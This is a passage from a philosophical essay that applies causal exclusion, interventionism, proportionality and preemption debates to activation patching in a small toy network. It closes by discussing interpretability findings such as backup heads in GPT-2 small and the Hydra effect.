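No patch could provide evidence for one graph over the other. In the graph with the arrow from the feature, the values of K1 to K4 depend on both the activations and the feature. But the activations determine the feature, so any rule that uses both can be rewritten to use the activations alone. The graph without the arrow can therefore match every prediction of the graph with it, even for strange patches such as (1,1). That patch is strange because H3 and H4 are equal, which makes the feature "same" by definition, while their sum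 is 2 and the network answers as if the pair were different. This is awkward for anyone who wants the definition to cover such states, but it doesn't favour either graph, since both have an arrow from the activations.

Like the outputs, the formulas for K2 don't settle whether the feature is idle. One formula is ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2), which has no term for the feature. For ordinary inputs, ReLU(D2 − D1) gives the same numbers using only features, where D1 is 1 if the first pair is different and 0 if it is the same, and D2 is defined the same way for the second pair. The first formula also remains correct for patches such as (1,1). That is a good reason to regard the activations as the fuller description of the network, but not a reason to think the feature is idle within the range where both formulas hold.

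So Baumgartner is right that the data fit both graphs. It is less clear that the graphs represent different causal structures. Woodward's theory holds that there is no causal difference without a difference in what manipulations would do. By that standard, the two graphs represent the same causal structure, and the extra arrow is only a difference in presentation. An epiphenomenalist about the mind will find this unsatisfying, because she thinks there is a fact about whether her decision does anything. It is hard to say what the corresponding fact about the network would be, since everyone agrees on every formula and on the result of every patch.

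Baumgartner's own treatment of cholesterol also supports letting the neurons change with the feature. "The second pair is the same" was defined as H3 and H4 being equal, so the feature is related to the activations by definition, as total cholesterol is to its two kinds. On his account, variables related in this way cannot confound one another, so the experimenter needs no extra principle to let H3 and H4 change. The rejoinder is therefore much weaker against the network's feature than against the mind. But on this account the feature has no causal powers of its own. It affects the answer because the activations do, much as total cholesterol affects the heart because its two kinds do. Interpretability researchers can probably accept that, since they never designed their experiments to find effects that a model's neurons could not account for.

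The amendment still faces a methodological objection from Baetu, who argues in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* that experiments establish causes by ruling out alternative explanations, and that declaring a known confounder exempt cannot rescue an experiment. He thinks Woodward's worry about holding variables fixed comes from an unusual type of experiment, in which one system serves as both test and control. Most biomedical experiments run a treated group alongside an untreated one. The two groups need only be comparable, so the researcher needn't know all the background causes or hold them constant.

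Activation patching makes the patched and unpatched runs as comparable as possible, since they are identical up to the layer where the experimenter intervenes. Even so, the difference between the runs can still be described in terms of either the activations or the feature. Baetu regards this problem as uncertainty about the physical interpretation of a variable, which only further information can reduce. The control patch from (1,0) to (0,1) provides some of that information for the network, because it changes the activations without changing the answer.

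### Leaving the neurons out of the model

Another reply, proposed by Markus Eronen in 2012, keeps supervenience out of causal models. If the feature and its activations cannot vary independently, they should not appear in the same model, and the experimenter can study the feature in a model that omits H3 and H4. In *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (2024), Rellihan similarly tests a higher-level property and each of its realisers in separate sets of variables.

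Leaving a variable out of the model doesn't help by itself, because Woodward's original conditions also cover causes that the model omits. Baumgartner shows that revising the conditions to cover only variables in the model would count ordinary confounding as causation. An experimenter could then make almost anything count as a cause by leaving out the right variable. In the damaged copy, for example, the tool that always writes to H3 and H4 together made H4 appear to matter. If the model omits H3, the change to H4 counts as a clean intervention, and the revised definition makes H4 a cause of the answer.

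Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, strengthen the exclusion argument so that it survives even if no model ever contains both levels. It takes the form of a contradiction, and with the network's variables it goes as follows:

1. Suppose the feature causes the answer, in some model that omits H3 and H4.
2. Replace the feature in that model with the pair of activations. Some change to the activations changes the feature and with it the answer, so the activations cause the answer too.
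3. A patch that changes the feature always changes the activations, so the patch is a cause of both.
4. The activations reach the answer by a path that does not go through the feature, because supervenience is not causation.
5. So the patch was not an intervention on the feature with respect to the answer, which contradicts the supposition.

Every model in this argument satisfies independent fixability. The argument also doesn't assume the completeness of physics, so it is a problem for dualists who accept supervenience as well as for physicalists. Woodward's exemption blocks the argument, because under the amended definition the extra path through the activations no longer disqualifies the patch as an intervention. Leaving the neurons out can make a model tidier, but it isn't what blocks the argument.

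Rellihan raises a different difficulty, arguing that a property defined by its effects is not distinct enough from them to count as their cause. The argument applies to role functionalism, which identifies a mental property such as pain with having some state that plays a certain causal role, including typical effects. The same problem would arise if "different" meant "the state that reverses the answer a matching pair would have produced". Nobody could then set the feature independently of its effect on the answer. Defining the feature by whether H3 and H4 are equal avoids this problem, because that definition does not refer to the feature's effects.

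### Blaming supervenience

Eronen and Brooks think the problem arises when philosophers add supervenience to interventionism, which was not designed for it. Supervenience concerns only which changes can occur without which others, so it can hold in very different relationships. A sum supervenes on its terms by definition, and a wall supervenes on its bricks because it is made of them. Within interventionism, these cases look like each other and like two effects of a common cause, because any intervention that changes the supervening variable also changes its base. They point out that no serious researcher would be satisfied to learn only that two such variables have a common cause.

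They propose keeping interventionism but giving up supervenience as a description of how levels are related. They also accuse Baumgartner of treating questions about how we represent and discover causes as a distraction from metaphysics, which they think amounts to rejecting interventionism from the start.

The drawback is that one must say what connects the levels in each case. This is easy for the small network, because one can write down the feature as a function of two numbers. It may be very hard for a brain. A large language model is somewhere in between, because researchers can read every activation but do not know in advance which function of the activations corresponds to "the subject is plural".

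### The dispute about Bayesian networks

Interventionists often represent causes with causal Bayesian networks, which combine a graph of causal arrows with probabilities for the variables. These networks satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, we learn nothing more about it from other variables that it does not affect.

In 2017 Gebharter used this framework to restate the exclusion argument. He treated supervenience formally as if it were an arrow from the base to the supervening property, and asked whether a further arrow from that property to the effect would add anything. Once we know the base, the supervening property has only one possible value, so learning that value cannot change the probability of anything else. An arrow that never changes the probabilities is redundant, so Gebharter concluded that the supervening property is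 not a cause.

In the small network, eight inputs have a matching first pair. If we treat them as equally likely, the probability of "no" is one half. Learning that (H3, H4) is (1,0) raises it to 1, and also learning that the second pair differs leaves it at 1, so the arrow from the feature to the answer is redundant. But if we instead learn first that the second pair differs, the probability is already 1, and learning whether the activations are (1,0) or (0,1) adds nothing. By this standard we could delete the arrow from the activations and keep the one from the feature. This symmetry disappears in the damaged copy, where (1,0) gives "no" and (0,1) gives "yes", so the exact activations still carry information once we know the feature.

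Stern and Eva (2023) defend interventionism by denying that this kind of redundancy shows a lack of causal relevance. They argue that Gebharter relies on unmotivated assumptions about how Bayesian networks relate to causes, and they develop rules for causal inference in systems with several levels. The small network supports their complaint, since a test that lets us discard either of two arrows cannot show which one represents the real cause. But ordinary methods for learning causes from probabilities drop redundant arrows, so an interventionist who accepts this defence and wants to keep some of them needs a separate theory of when to do so.

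### Loosening supervenience

Gebharter and Sekatskaya offer a way to avoid the conclusion of their own argument, which is to replace strict supervenience with a probabilistic version. Strict supervenience requires each state of the base to fix the supervening property with probability 1. The probabilistic version requires that every value of the supervening property have some realiser, and that any two of its values be associated with different probabilities for at least one state of the base.

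Their example has a mental variable with two values, m1 and m2, and a brain variable with four equally likely states, p1 to p4. The probability of m1 is 0.75 given p1, 0.5 given p2, 0.25 given p3 and 0 given p4. The brain state still constrains the mental state, and p4 rules out m1. But since p2 is compatible with both mental values, an intervention could change m1 to m2 while the brain stayed in p2, which strict supervenience does not allow.

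Gebharter and Sekatskaya motivate the proposal by comparing it with the history of causation. Until the eighteenth century, philosophers generally held that a cause must necessitate its effect, whereas many now accept causes that only make their effects more probable. The relation between levels might be relaxed in a similar way. The main problem is that if a mental change can alter a physical outcome while the brain state stays the same, then physical causes are not sufficient for physical effects. They accept that one may have to choose between the completeness of physics and the mind's influence on the body. A more cautious option is to say that mental states cause only other mental states.

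None of this helps with the small network, because no pattern of its activations is compatible with both values of the feature. The probability of "same" is 1 given (0,0), and the probability of "different" is 1 given (1,0) or (0,1). The network satisfies the looser definition only because strict supervenience is an extreme case of it. Randomness in a language model's choice of words would not loosen the relation between activations and feature, because it enters between the activations and the output.

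However, a feature can seem to change independently of its realiser when the description of the activations is incomplete. Suppose an experimenter records H3 but not H4, and all inputs are equally likely. When H3 is 1, X3 and X4 certainly differ. When H3 is 0, the pair (X3, X4) may be (0,0), (1,1) or (0,1), so the two values are the same with a probability of two thirds. If she changed the feature from "same" to "different" while H3 stayed at 0, she would seem to have left the realiser alone, but she would have changed H4. In a large model, researchers usually examine one layer or one set of directions at a time, so apparent independence of this sort is more likely to mean that they have overlooked part of the realiser.

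### Constitution instead of causation

Some philosophers of science interpret these experiments using research on mechanisms, which concerns how the parts of a system make up what the whole does. Carl Craver's account of such experiments is called mutual manipulability. As Blanchard summarises it, a part is relevant to a whole's behaviour if intervening on the part would change that behaviour and intervening on the whole would change the part. Sodium channels belong to the mechanism of a neuron's electrical impulse because blocking them disrupts the impulse and triggering the impulse changes the channels. This relevance is constitutive, meaning that the channels' activity is part of the impulse rather than an earlier cause of it.

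In the small network, the whole is the network's judgement of the two pairs, and the parts are its neurons. Setting H3 to 0 on the input (1,1,1,0) changes the judgement. Changing the input to (1,1,0,0), so that the second pair matches, changes H3. So H3 is part of the mechanism. In the damaged copy, H4 meets only half of the condition. It changes when the network judges a new pair, but changing it doesn't affect the judgement, because the rest of the network never uses the information it carries.

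Craver built his account of mutual manipulation on Woodward's theory, but Woodward's original definitions make half of that manipulation impossible. Under those definitions, anything that changes both the whole's behaviour and a part's behaviour counts as a direct cause of each. It therefore affects the part by a path that does not go through the whole, so it cannot be an intervention on the whole with respect to the part.

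In *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Romero accepts that the experiments are fat-handed, meaning that a single manipulation affects the whole and the part together. We then need not suppose that either affects the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, use fat-handedness to identify constitution. They argue that if every possible intervention on a phenomenon changes some of its parts, the best explanation is that those parts constitute it.

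*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* stays closer to laboratory practice and points out that scientists routinely carry out mutual manipulations. When they say they are intervening on the whole, they are usually intervening on its input, which then causally affects the parts. When they intervene on a part, the change affects other parts, which together produce the output. Each experiment therefore combines causal steps with constitutive ones. This describes the network well, since the experimenter gave it a new pair to judge by changing X3, which is upstream of H3.

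With this distinction, one can sort the results of patching. All the changes below start from the input (1,1,1,0).

| What the experimenter changes | What changes with it | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| X3, from 1 to 0 | H3 goes from 1 to 0 | causal |
| (H3, H4), from (1,0) to (0,0) | the feature goes from "different" to "same" | constitutive |
| (H3, H4), from (1,0) to (0,0) | K2 and K4 go from 1 to 0 | causal |
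| (H3, H4), from (1,0) to (0,0) | the answer goes from "no" to "yes" | causal |

Once the patch makes H3 and H4 equal, the feature is already "same", so there is no further step in which they cause it to change. Their effects on later layers are causal, because each layer computes its values from the one before and an experimenter can interrupt the connection. If she freezes K2 and K4 at 1 while patching H3 and H4, the answer will stay at "no". She could not do anything similar to keep the feature at "different" once the activations are (0,0).

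The distinction also rules out saying that the feature causes the activations that realise it, though it may cause activations in later layers. Woodward makes a similar distinction in biology. He finds it incoherent to say that a whole causes its parts, because wholes and parts are things and only variables can be causes. Yet the voltage across a neuron's membrane can affect the ion channels in that membrane. If we accept his amended definition, "different" affects K2 in the same unobjectionable way.

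Someone who prefers the constitutive reading can decline that last step and say that the activations which constitute "different" affect K2, but she will still predict the same result for every patch. Experimenters can use her reading to tell a realiser from a confound such as tense, because a better source sentence can separate a subject's number from the tense but not from the activity that realises the number. The definitions establish which changes are inseparable in the small network. Nobody can try every possible patch in a large model, so when researchers fail to separate two changes, they may just not have found the right source sentence yet.

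## Whether the feature or the exact neural state makes the difference

The activations can change without changing the feature, as when (1,0) becomes (0,1) and the two values still differ, but the feature cannot change unless the activations do. An experimenter can therefore check whether every change in the activations affects the answer, or only the changes that also alter the feature. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to its effect, the result is direct evidence about which level, the feature or the activations, is the cause. Philosophers who accept that view of causation disagree about whether the other level is also a cause.

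### Lewis's dependence test

The inference from patching relies on David Lewis's counterfactual theory, which begins with a test for whether one event depends on another. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, state the test as a pair of conditionals: if the cause occurs, the effect occurs, and if the cause does not occur, neither does the effect. Lewis judges such conditionals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If P, then Q" is true if, among the worlds where P holds, Q holds in those most similar to the actual one. He thinks no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself, so the first conditional is automatically true of any two events that both happened, and only the second needs to be checked.

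The comparison must hold fixed whatever led to the cause. Otherwise a barometer's low reading would seem to cause a storm, because a higher reading would have meant higher air pressure, and so no storm. Lewis avoids this by imagining a miracle that changes the cause but leaves the past unchanged, and List and Menzies point out that interventions play the same role in Woodward's theory. A patch actually makes such a change, altering the neural state while leaving earlier events as they were.

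On the input (1,1,1,0), the feature passes the test. If the second pair had been the same, H3 and H4 would have been in (0,0), the only state that ordinarily realises "same", and the answer would have been "yes". No backup cause would have produced "no" anyway, though when there is one, the test can miss a real cause. It is harder to say whether the answer depends on the exact state (1,0). If H3 and H4 had not been in that state, they might have been in (0,0), which gives "yes", or in (0,1), which gives "no".

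### Yablo's proportionality

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains that "the scarlet colour caused her to peck" is worse than "the red colour caused her to peck" because it omits that other shades of red would have had the same effect. Yablo says that the red colour is proportional to the pecking.

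His definition uses the relation between a determinable, such as red, and its determinates, which are more specific ways of having it, such as scarlet. As Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reports it, a property C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

- for any determinable of C, if it had obtained without C, E would not have obtained;
- for any determinate of C, if C had obtained without it, E would still have obtained.

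The state (1,0) is one way for H3 and H4 to differ, as scarlet is one way to be red. It fails the first condition because the answer would still have been "no" if they had differed through (0,1) instead. For the same reason, "different" meets the second condition. It also meets the first, because anything more general, such as H3 and H4 being in one of their ordinary states, could have held with (0,0), and the answer would then have been "yes". In the damaged copy, H4 has no effect on later layers and (0,1) gives "yes", so "different" is too general and (1,0) is the proportional cause of "no".

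### When a feature excludes its realiser

List and Menzies keep the idea but drop the comparison with colours, because many physicalists doubt that a mental state relates to a brain state as red does to scarlet. On their definition, F makes a difference to G if and only if G is present in all the closest worlds where F is present, and absent in all the closest worlds where F is absent. Unlike Lewis, they allow several worlds to count as maximally similar to the actual one, so the first condition can fail even when F and G are both present in the actual world.

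Their example is a drug that cures an illness only at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because a patient who takes 100 mg stays ill, and taking exactly 150 mg did not, because 200 mg would also have worked.

List and Menzies replace Kim's premise about sufficient causes with the principle that a property and its realiser never both make the difference to the same effect, and they prove that this holds for some systems and not for others. Where it does hold, the exclusion can run in either direction. They call it downwards exclusion when the higher-level property is a cause and its realiser is not, and they prove that this happens exactly when two conditions are met:

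- the higher-level property makes a difference to the effect;
- among the closest worlds without the actual realiser, at least one has both the higher-level property and the effect.

If the first condition holds and the second does not, both the property and its realiser are causes.

### Which alternative counts as nearest

For the network on (1,1,1,0), the relevant worlds are the possible patches to H3 and H4. If we rank them by straight-line distance from the actual state (1,0), then (0,0) is at distance 1 and (0,1) is at distance √2, or about 1.41.

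By this ranking, the feature makes a difference. The closest world with "different" is the actual run, where the answer is "no", and the closest world with "same" is (0,0), where the answer is "yes". But (0,0) is also the closest world without (1,0), and it lacks the feature, so no closest world without (1,0) has both "different" and the answer "no". The second condition therefore fails, so nothing is excluded, and the feature and the exact state are both causes.

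Now suppose that swapping one realiser for another counts as a smaller change than changing the feature. The feature still makes a difference. But the closest world without (1,0) is now (0,1), where the pair is still different and the answer is still "no". Both conditions hold, so the feature is a cause of the answer and the exact state is not. The formulas and the result of every patch are the same as before.

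The table adds a few more cases.

| Network | How alternatives are ranked | Nearest alternative to (1,0) | Is "different" a cause of "no"? | Is (1,0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | straight-line distance | (0,0) | yes | yes |
| intact | largest change in any one unit | (0,0) and (0,1), tied | yes | no |
| intact | other realiser first | (0,1) | yes | no |
| damaged | straight-line distance | (0,0) | yes | yes |
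| damaged | other realiser as close as the actual run | (0,1) | no | yes |

A tie in closeness is enough for exclusion, because only one of the closest worlds has to keep both the feature and the effect. The last row shows upwards exclusion, the kind Kim had in mind. If (0,1) is as close as the actual run, it is one of the closest worlds in which the pair is different, and the damaged copy answers "yes" in that world.

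If closeness is measured by straight-line distance, the intact and damaged networks get the same verdict, because they differ only in their response to (0,1), which is too far away to affect it. List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-sensitive if the effect is absent in every closest world that lacks the actual realiser but keeps the feature. By straight-line distance there are no such worlds, so the condition holds trivially. Even the intact network therefore counts as realisation-sensitive, although its two realisers of "different" have identical effects.

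There is also no obvious reason to measure distance at this layer. In the next one, patching in (0,1) leaves K1 to K4 at (0,1,0,1), a distance of 0, while patching in (0,0) moves them to (0,0,0,0), a distance of 1.41, which reverses the ranking. Measuring distance there comes close to assuming the conclusion, although it may seem better because it reflects what the rest of the network responds to. Two states count as near because they have the same effects, and the argument then uses their nearness to show that the difference between them is irrelevant.

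The comparison has to exclude the state (1,1), in which the feature is "same" but the answer is "no". This state also lies at distance 1 from (1,0). If it counted as a close alternative, one of the two nearest alternatives would change the answer and the other would not, so neither the feature nor the exact state would be a cause. No ordinary input produces (1,1), which is a reason to exclude it, but that reason is not part of the formal definition.

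List and Menzies say that the ranking depends on context. They think that sciences above physics usually require a causal relation to survive changes in how its cause is realised, and they compare this with our preference for causes that do not depend on delicate circumstances. Shooting someone at close range would kill them in almost any circumstances. By contrast, Lewis imagined writing a reference that wins one candidate a job, so that another candidate moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Those descendants would never have lived, or died, without his letter, but few people would say that it caused their deaths. The comparison supports ranking other realisers first when the aim is to learn whether a feature is a robust cause, though someone repairing H3 would reasonably choose a different ranking.

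### Cause or explanation

Downwards exclusion is largely compatible with the experimental result once we specify the variable. It can sound absurd to an experimenter who has just changed the answer by overwriting (1,0) with (0,0), because it implies that (1,0) was not a cause of the answer. But List and Menzies's definition applies to properties that are either present or absent, such as being in (1,0), and they accept that this is a special case. They deny that being in (1,0), as opposed to any other state, made the difference. A variable that distinguishes all three ordinary states of H3 and H4 certainly affects the answer, and their argument does not exclude it.

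Woodward would count even the two-valued version as a cause. His 2018 paper requires only that some intervention changing the value of X also changes Y, and the patch (0,0) is enough. He also considers a stricter definition, which requires every intervention that makes a given change in X to have the same result. The two-valued version fails it because "not (1,0)" covers both (0,0) and (0,1), which have different results. He does not think either definition is more correct. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, he attributes his disagreement with Menzies partly to assumptions about how counterfactuals work.

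He holds that a proportional explanation is more informative, but that a disproportionate causal claim can still be true. Yablo's view is less clear. According to the Brains Blog, he thinks the claim about scarlet is false, but Woodward cites a passage in which Yablo does not make proportionality a condition of truth. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, calls these two positions strong and weak proportionality, respectively, and defends the strong one.

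Shapiro and Sober have an argument for the weak version, which Woodward endorses. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same effect. The small network has this structure, since (1,0) and (0,1) both give "no".

Other critics argue that strong proportionality would make many everyday claims false. We say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten it, so perhaps only consuming hemlock was proportional to his death. McDonald replies that we make the ordinary claim with certain alternatives in mind. If the only alternative to drinking the hemlock was not taking it at all, drinking it was proportional to his death. This reply keeps the everyday claim true, but it makes causes relative to the alternatives someone has in mind.

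Kim would reject the whole approach because he thinks a cause must produce its effect, which requires more than the effect depending on it. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. If it means that the cause guarantees the effect in many circumstances, then a man who takes contraceptive pills would be caused by them not to become pregnant. The network's formulas don't explain production any better, because they describe only how some values depend on others.

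A researcher needs strong proportionality only if she wants to claim that the feature caused the output and its realiser did not. Weak proportionality is enough for the more modest claim that the feature captures everything about the activations that mattered to the output.

### The choice of variables

Proportionality also depends on which values a variable can take. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) uses this to object to Woodward's earlier formulation. Suppose a colour variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable correlates perfectly with her pecking and seems as proportional as "red or not red".

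An experimenter who patches only (0,0) into runs that produced (1,0) is in the same position, because every change she makes alters the answer and she never tries (0,1).

McDonald replies that a variable should be exhaustive, meaning that its values cover all the relevant possibilities. Scarlet and cyan don't cover the possible colours of a target, unless the target comes from a factory that makes only those two. Likewise, if X3 were at least as large as X4 for every input, (0,1) would never occur, and "the pair is different" and "the state is (1,0)" would be true of exactly the same inputs. An experimenter who claims that a feature makes the difference therefore has to say which inputs the claim covers.

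Woodward has since revised his account. He now says we should compare the explanations we can actually formulate and prefer the one that more fully represents what the effect depends on. "Red or not red" is better than "scarlet or cyan" because it also covers crimson and green. The less detailed description is not always better on this account. A complete list of shades, with a note of which ones make Sophie peck, represents the same dependence as "red or not red", though less concisely. In the same way, a full table of the activations and their answers is as good as a statement about the feature.

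Franklin-Hall also argues that proportionality leads to explanations so abstract that they are almost empty. Suppose Sophie pecks when someone tickles her chin or stimulates her brain, as well as when she sees red. A single variable for "red, tickled or stimulated" fits her pecking better than colour alone. Woodward answers that this single variable combines variables that an experimenter can change separately. A blindfold stops Sophie from responding to colour but not to tickling, and the combined variable cannot represent that difference. In the network, "exactly one pair is different" corresponds exactly to the answer "no", but it does not represent that an experimenter can change the two pairs independently, one by patching H1 and H2 and the other by patching H3 and H4.

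### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's own test does without a ranking of alternatives. In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance* he describes it as a procedure: fix the higher-level variables by intervention, make further interventions on the lower-level ones that are consistent with those values, and see whether the effect changes. The activations are irrelevant to the answer, conditional on the feature, if three things are true:

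- some intervention on the feature changes the answer;
- some intervention on the activations changes the answer;
- once the feature has a given value, no change to the activations that is compatible with that value changes the answer.

(The first assumes Woodward's amended definition of an intervention.)

With inputs of 0 and 1, the intact network passes and the damaged copy fails, although the feature has the same number of realisers in both. As Woodward points out, having several realisers only means that different lower-level states give the feature the same value. Conditional irrelevance also requires those states to have the same effect.

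If the activations pass this test, Woodward concludes that an explanation in terms of the feature is no worse than one in terms of the activations. He does not conclude that it is better, or that the activations are not causes. He quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who say that nobody could model a bulldozer if they had to model its quarks. Describing a language model by its features would be useful for the same reason, if the features screened off most of its activations.

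Irrelevance can also be partial, and *Autonomy generalised* builds its account of higher-level explanation on this point. Woodward's example is a gas, which behaves the same way at a given temperature, pressure and volume for almost all arrangements of its molecules. The small network behaves similarly if we allow inputs larger than 1. "Different" then has many more realisers, such as (5,0). When the first pair matches, Y is 0.01 times the difference within the second pair, so the size of that difference affects Y, but the answer is always "no".

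When both pairs are mismatched, the size of the differences can also affect the answer. The network correctly says "yes" unless one difference is more than 199 times the other. On the input (1,0,200,0), K2 is 199, K3 is 1 and K4 is 200, so Y is 199 − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01 and the network wrongly says "no". Both (1,0) and (200,0) realise "different", but replacing either one with the other here changes the answer. Woodward allows for such cases by requiring irrelevance only within a range that includes the values most likely to occur. That is a reasonable way to describe the network, provided the researcher states the range.

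### Swapping realisers as an experiment

Conditional irrelevance can be tested directly by patching. The experimenter patches in activations from a source input that has the same value of the feature but a different realiser, and checks whether the output stays the same. She also patches in activations from sources with the other value, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. She needs both kinds of patch because activations that have no effect on the output would always pass the first check.

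The 256 combinations of base and source input for the small network divide as follows.

| What the patch writes into (H3, H4) | Patches | Answer changes, intact network | Answer changes, damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state already there | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| the other realiser of the same value | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| a realiser of the other value | 128 | 128 | 64 |

Only 32 of the patches test whether the realiser matters, and 96 change nothing, so an overall score can hide a failure. The damaged copy matches the algorithm's prediction for 192 of the 256 combinations, or 75 per cent, even though swapping the two realisers of "different" changes its answer every time. Reporting the three groups separately would reveal the fault.

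To do a realiser swap for "the subject is plural" in a trained language model, an experimenter might replace the activations for "the dogs" with those for "the doctors" and check that the verb stays plural. She should choose sources whose activations are far apart, since nearly identical activations would probably produce the same verb anyway. She should also vary the rest of the sentence, because a realiser may be irrelevant in one context and matter in another, as (200,0) did.

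A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. The patch may have carried over another feature, such as tense, or the network may respond to a narrower property than the one the experimenter named. Or the choice of realiser may usually make no difference, and the swap happened to use an exception. The experimenter could test the first explanation with a better-matched source. To separate the other two, she would need to swap in many realisers and see whether the failures follow a pattern.

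The result also depends on the outcome she measures. Whether the subject is "dogs" or "doctors" may not affect whether the verb is plural, but it could easily affect which verb the model chooses. Conditional irrelevance always concerns a particular effect, so a realiser that is conditionally irrelevant to a verb's number may still affect other things the model does.

### Populations of neurons in brains

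Neuroscientists also have to choose between individual neurons and the patterns they form together. List and Menzies take an example from Woodward, in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes the intention to reach for a particular target. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate.

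List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused its movement and that the exact firing pattern did not. They assume that if the neurons had not fired in that pattern, they would have fired in another that realised the same intention and led to the same movement. This is plausible, but the program's success in predicting the movement from average firing rates shows only that those rates carry information about it. To test the assumption, an experimenter would have to change the sequence of firing while keeping the average, and see whether the monkey still reached for the same target.

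*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, defends a similar view of more recent models in neuroscience. These models describe the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space, and a computation as the point's movement through the space. The abstract argues that positions in the space are causes by Woodward's standard, and that the neurons realising these positions do not exclude them as causes. Part of the argument is that many neurons respond to a mixture of things, so no single neuron corresponds to the variable that a task requires.

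It answers the objection that such variables merely redescribe the computation by arguing that researchers can intervene on them selectively. It also cites evidence that the models remain stable across animals and across changes in which neurons are active. We would expect that stability if the choice of neurons were irrelevant, but it is weaker evidence than a swap. Two animals differ in many ways besides their neurons' firing patterns, and one brain may compensate for differences that would matter in another.

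The abstract claims that only the population level provides the information needed to say how behaviour would have differed, which goes further than Woodward's test. If the individual neurons determine the position of the population, a complete description of them also contains that information, even if it would be hard to extract.

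## Causes that an intervention misses because of backups

An experimenter who changes the activity that realises a feature and sees no change in the output cannot conclude that the feature is idle if something else was ready to produce the same output. Philosophers call such cases preemption, and they are the standard problem for counterfactual theories of causation. Suppose an assassin shoots and kills someone while an accomplice stands by, ready to fire if she loses her nerve. The victim would have died without her shot, so by Lewis's test the death does not depend on it. In Kim's firing squad both shots hit, but here only the assassin fires, so her shot is the only cause of death, and the test fails to identify it.

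### A backup pair of neurons

To build a backup into the small network, we can add two neurons that read the second pair of inputs and also H3 and H4:

```
G3 = ReLU(X3 − X4 − H3)         G4 = ReLU(X4 − X3 − H4)
```

The second hidden layer now uses H3 + H4 + G3 + G4 wherever it used H3 + H4. On ordinary inputs G3 and G4 always output 0, because H3 and H4 already account for any difference between X3 and X4. The network still answers all sixteen inputs correctly.

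Without the backup G3, patching (0,0) into H3 and H4 on the input (1,1,1,0) changes the answer from "no" to "yes". With the backup, the same patch makes G3 rise from 0 to 1, so the second hidden layer receives the same total as in the unpatched run and the answer stays "no". Yet in the unpatched run, H3 alone supplied the signal.

Patching in the other direction still works. On (1,1,0,0), a patch of (1,0) changes "yes" to "no", because the backup can replace a missing signal but cannot cancel an extra one. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the algorithm predicts 192 answers (75 per cent) correctly. The damaged copy gets the same score, even though it has a broken part rather than a spare one.

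Lewis knew about preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* recounts his view that dependence is enough for causation but not required, and that a cause can reach its effect through a chain in which each event depends on the one before. H3 still does not count as a cause on this view, because a chain from H3 to the answer would have to pass through K2 or K4, and with the backup in place both keep their values when H3 changes.

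Tracing chains of dependence can also give too many causes. In an example by Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. The patched network has the same structure. The patch makes G3 fire, and with H3 at 0, the answer "no" depends on G3. By this chain, the patch counts as a cause of an answer that the network would have given without it.

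The feature has a better claim to being a cause than H3 does if we define it broadly enough. Suppose we count the second pair as "different" whenever any of the four neurons is above 0. Then the (0,0) patch never changed the feature, because G3 switched on and realised it. Setting all four neurons to 0 does change the feature, and the answer becomes "yes". The null result therefore concerned only one of the two places in the network that can realise the feature.

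### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers studied how the model completes sentences about two people. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the correct next word is the recipient's name, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Three of the 26, the name mover heads, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these three, other heads that normally did little of the copying took it over. They called these backup name mover heads.

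Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how much the backup heads hide the effect of removing the name movers. On their sentences, the margin between the two names was 2.57, and removing all three name movers reduced it only to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The drop in the margin alone would suggest that the name movers contribute about a ninth of it.

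McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation between whole layers. Their model had 7 billion parameters and belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final step converts this total into a score for every possible next word. A layer can therefore affect the score directly, through what it adds, or indirectly, through what later layers do in response. This gives two measures of its importance:

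- The total effect is the change in the score when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets every later layer respond.
- The direct effect is the change when she replaces the layer's output but holds every later layer at its ordinary output.

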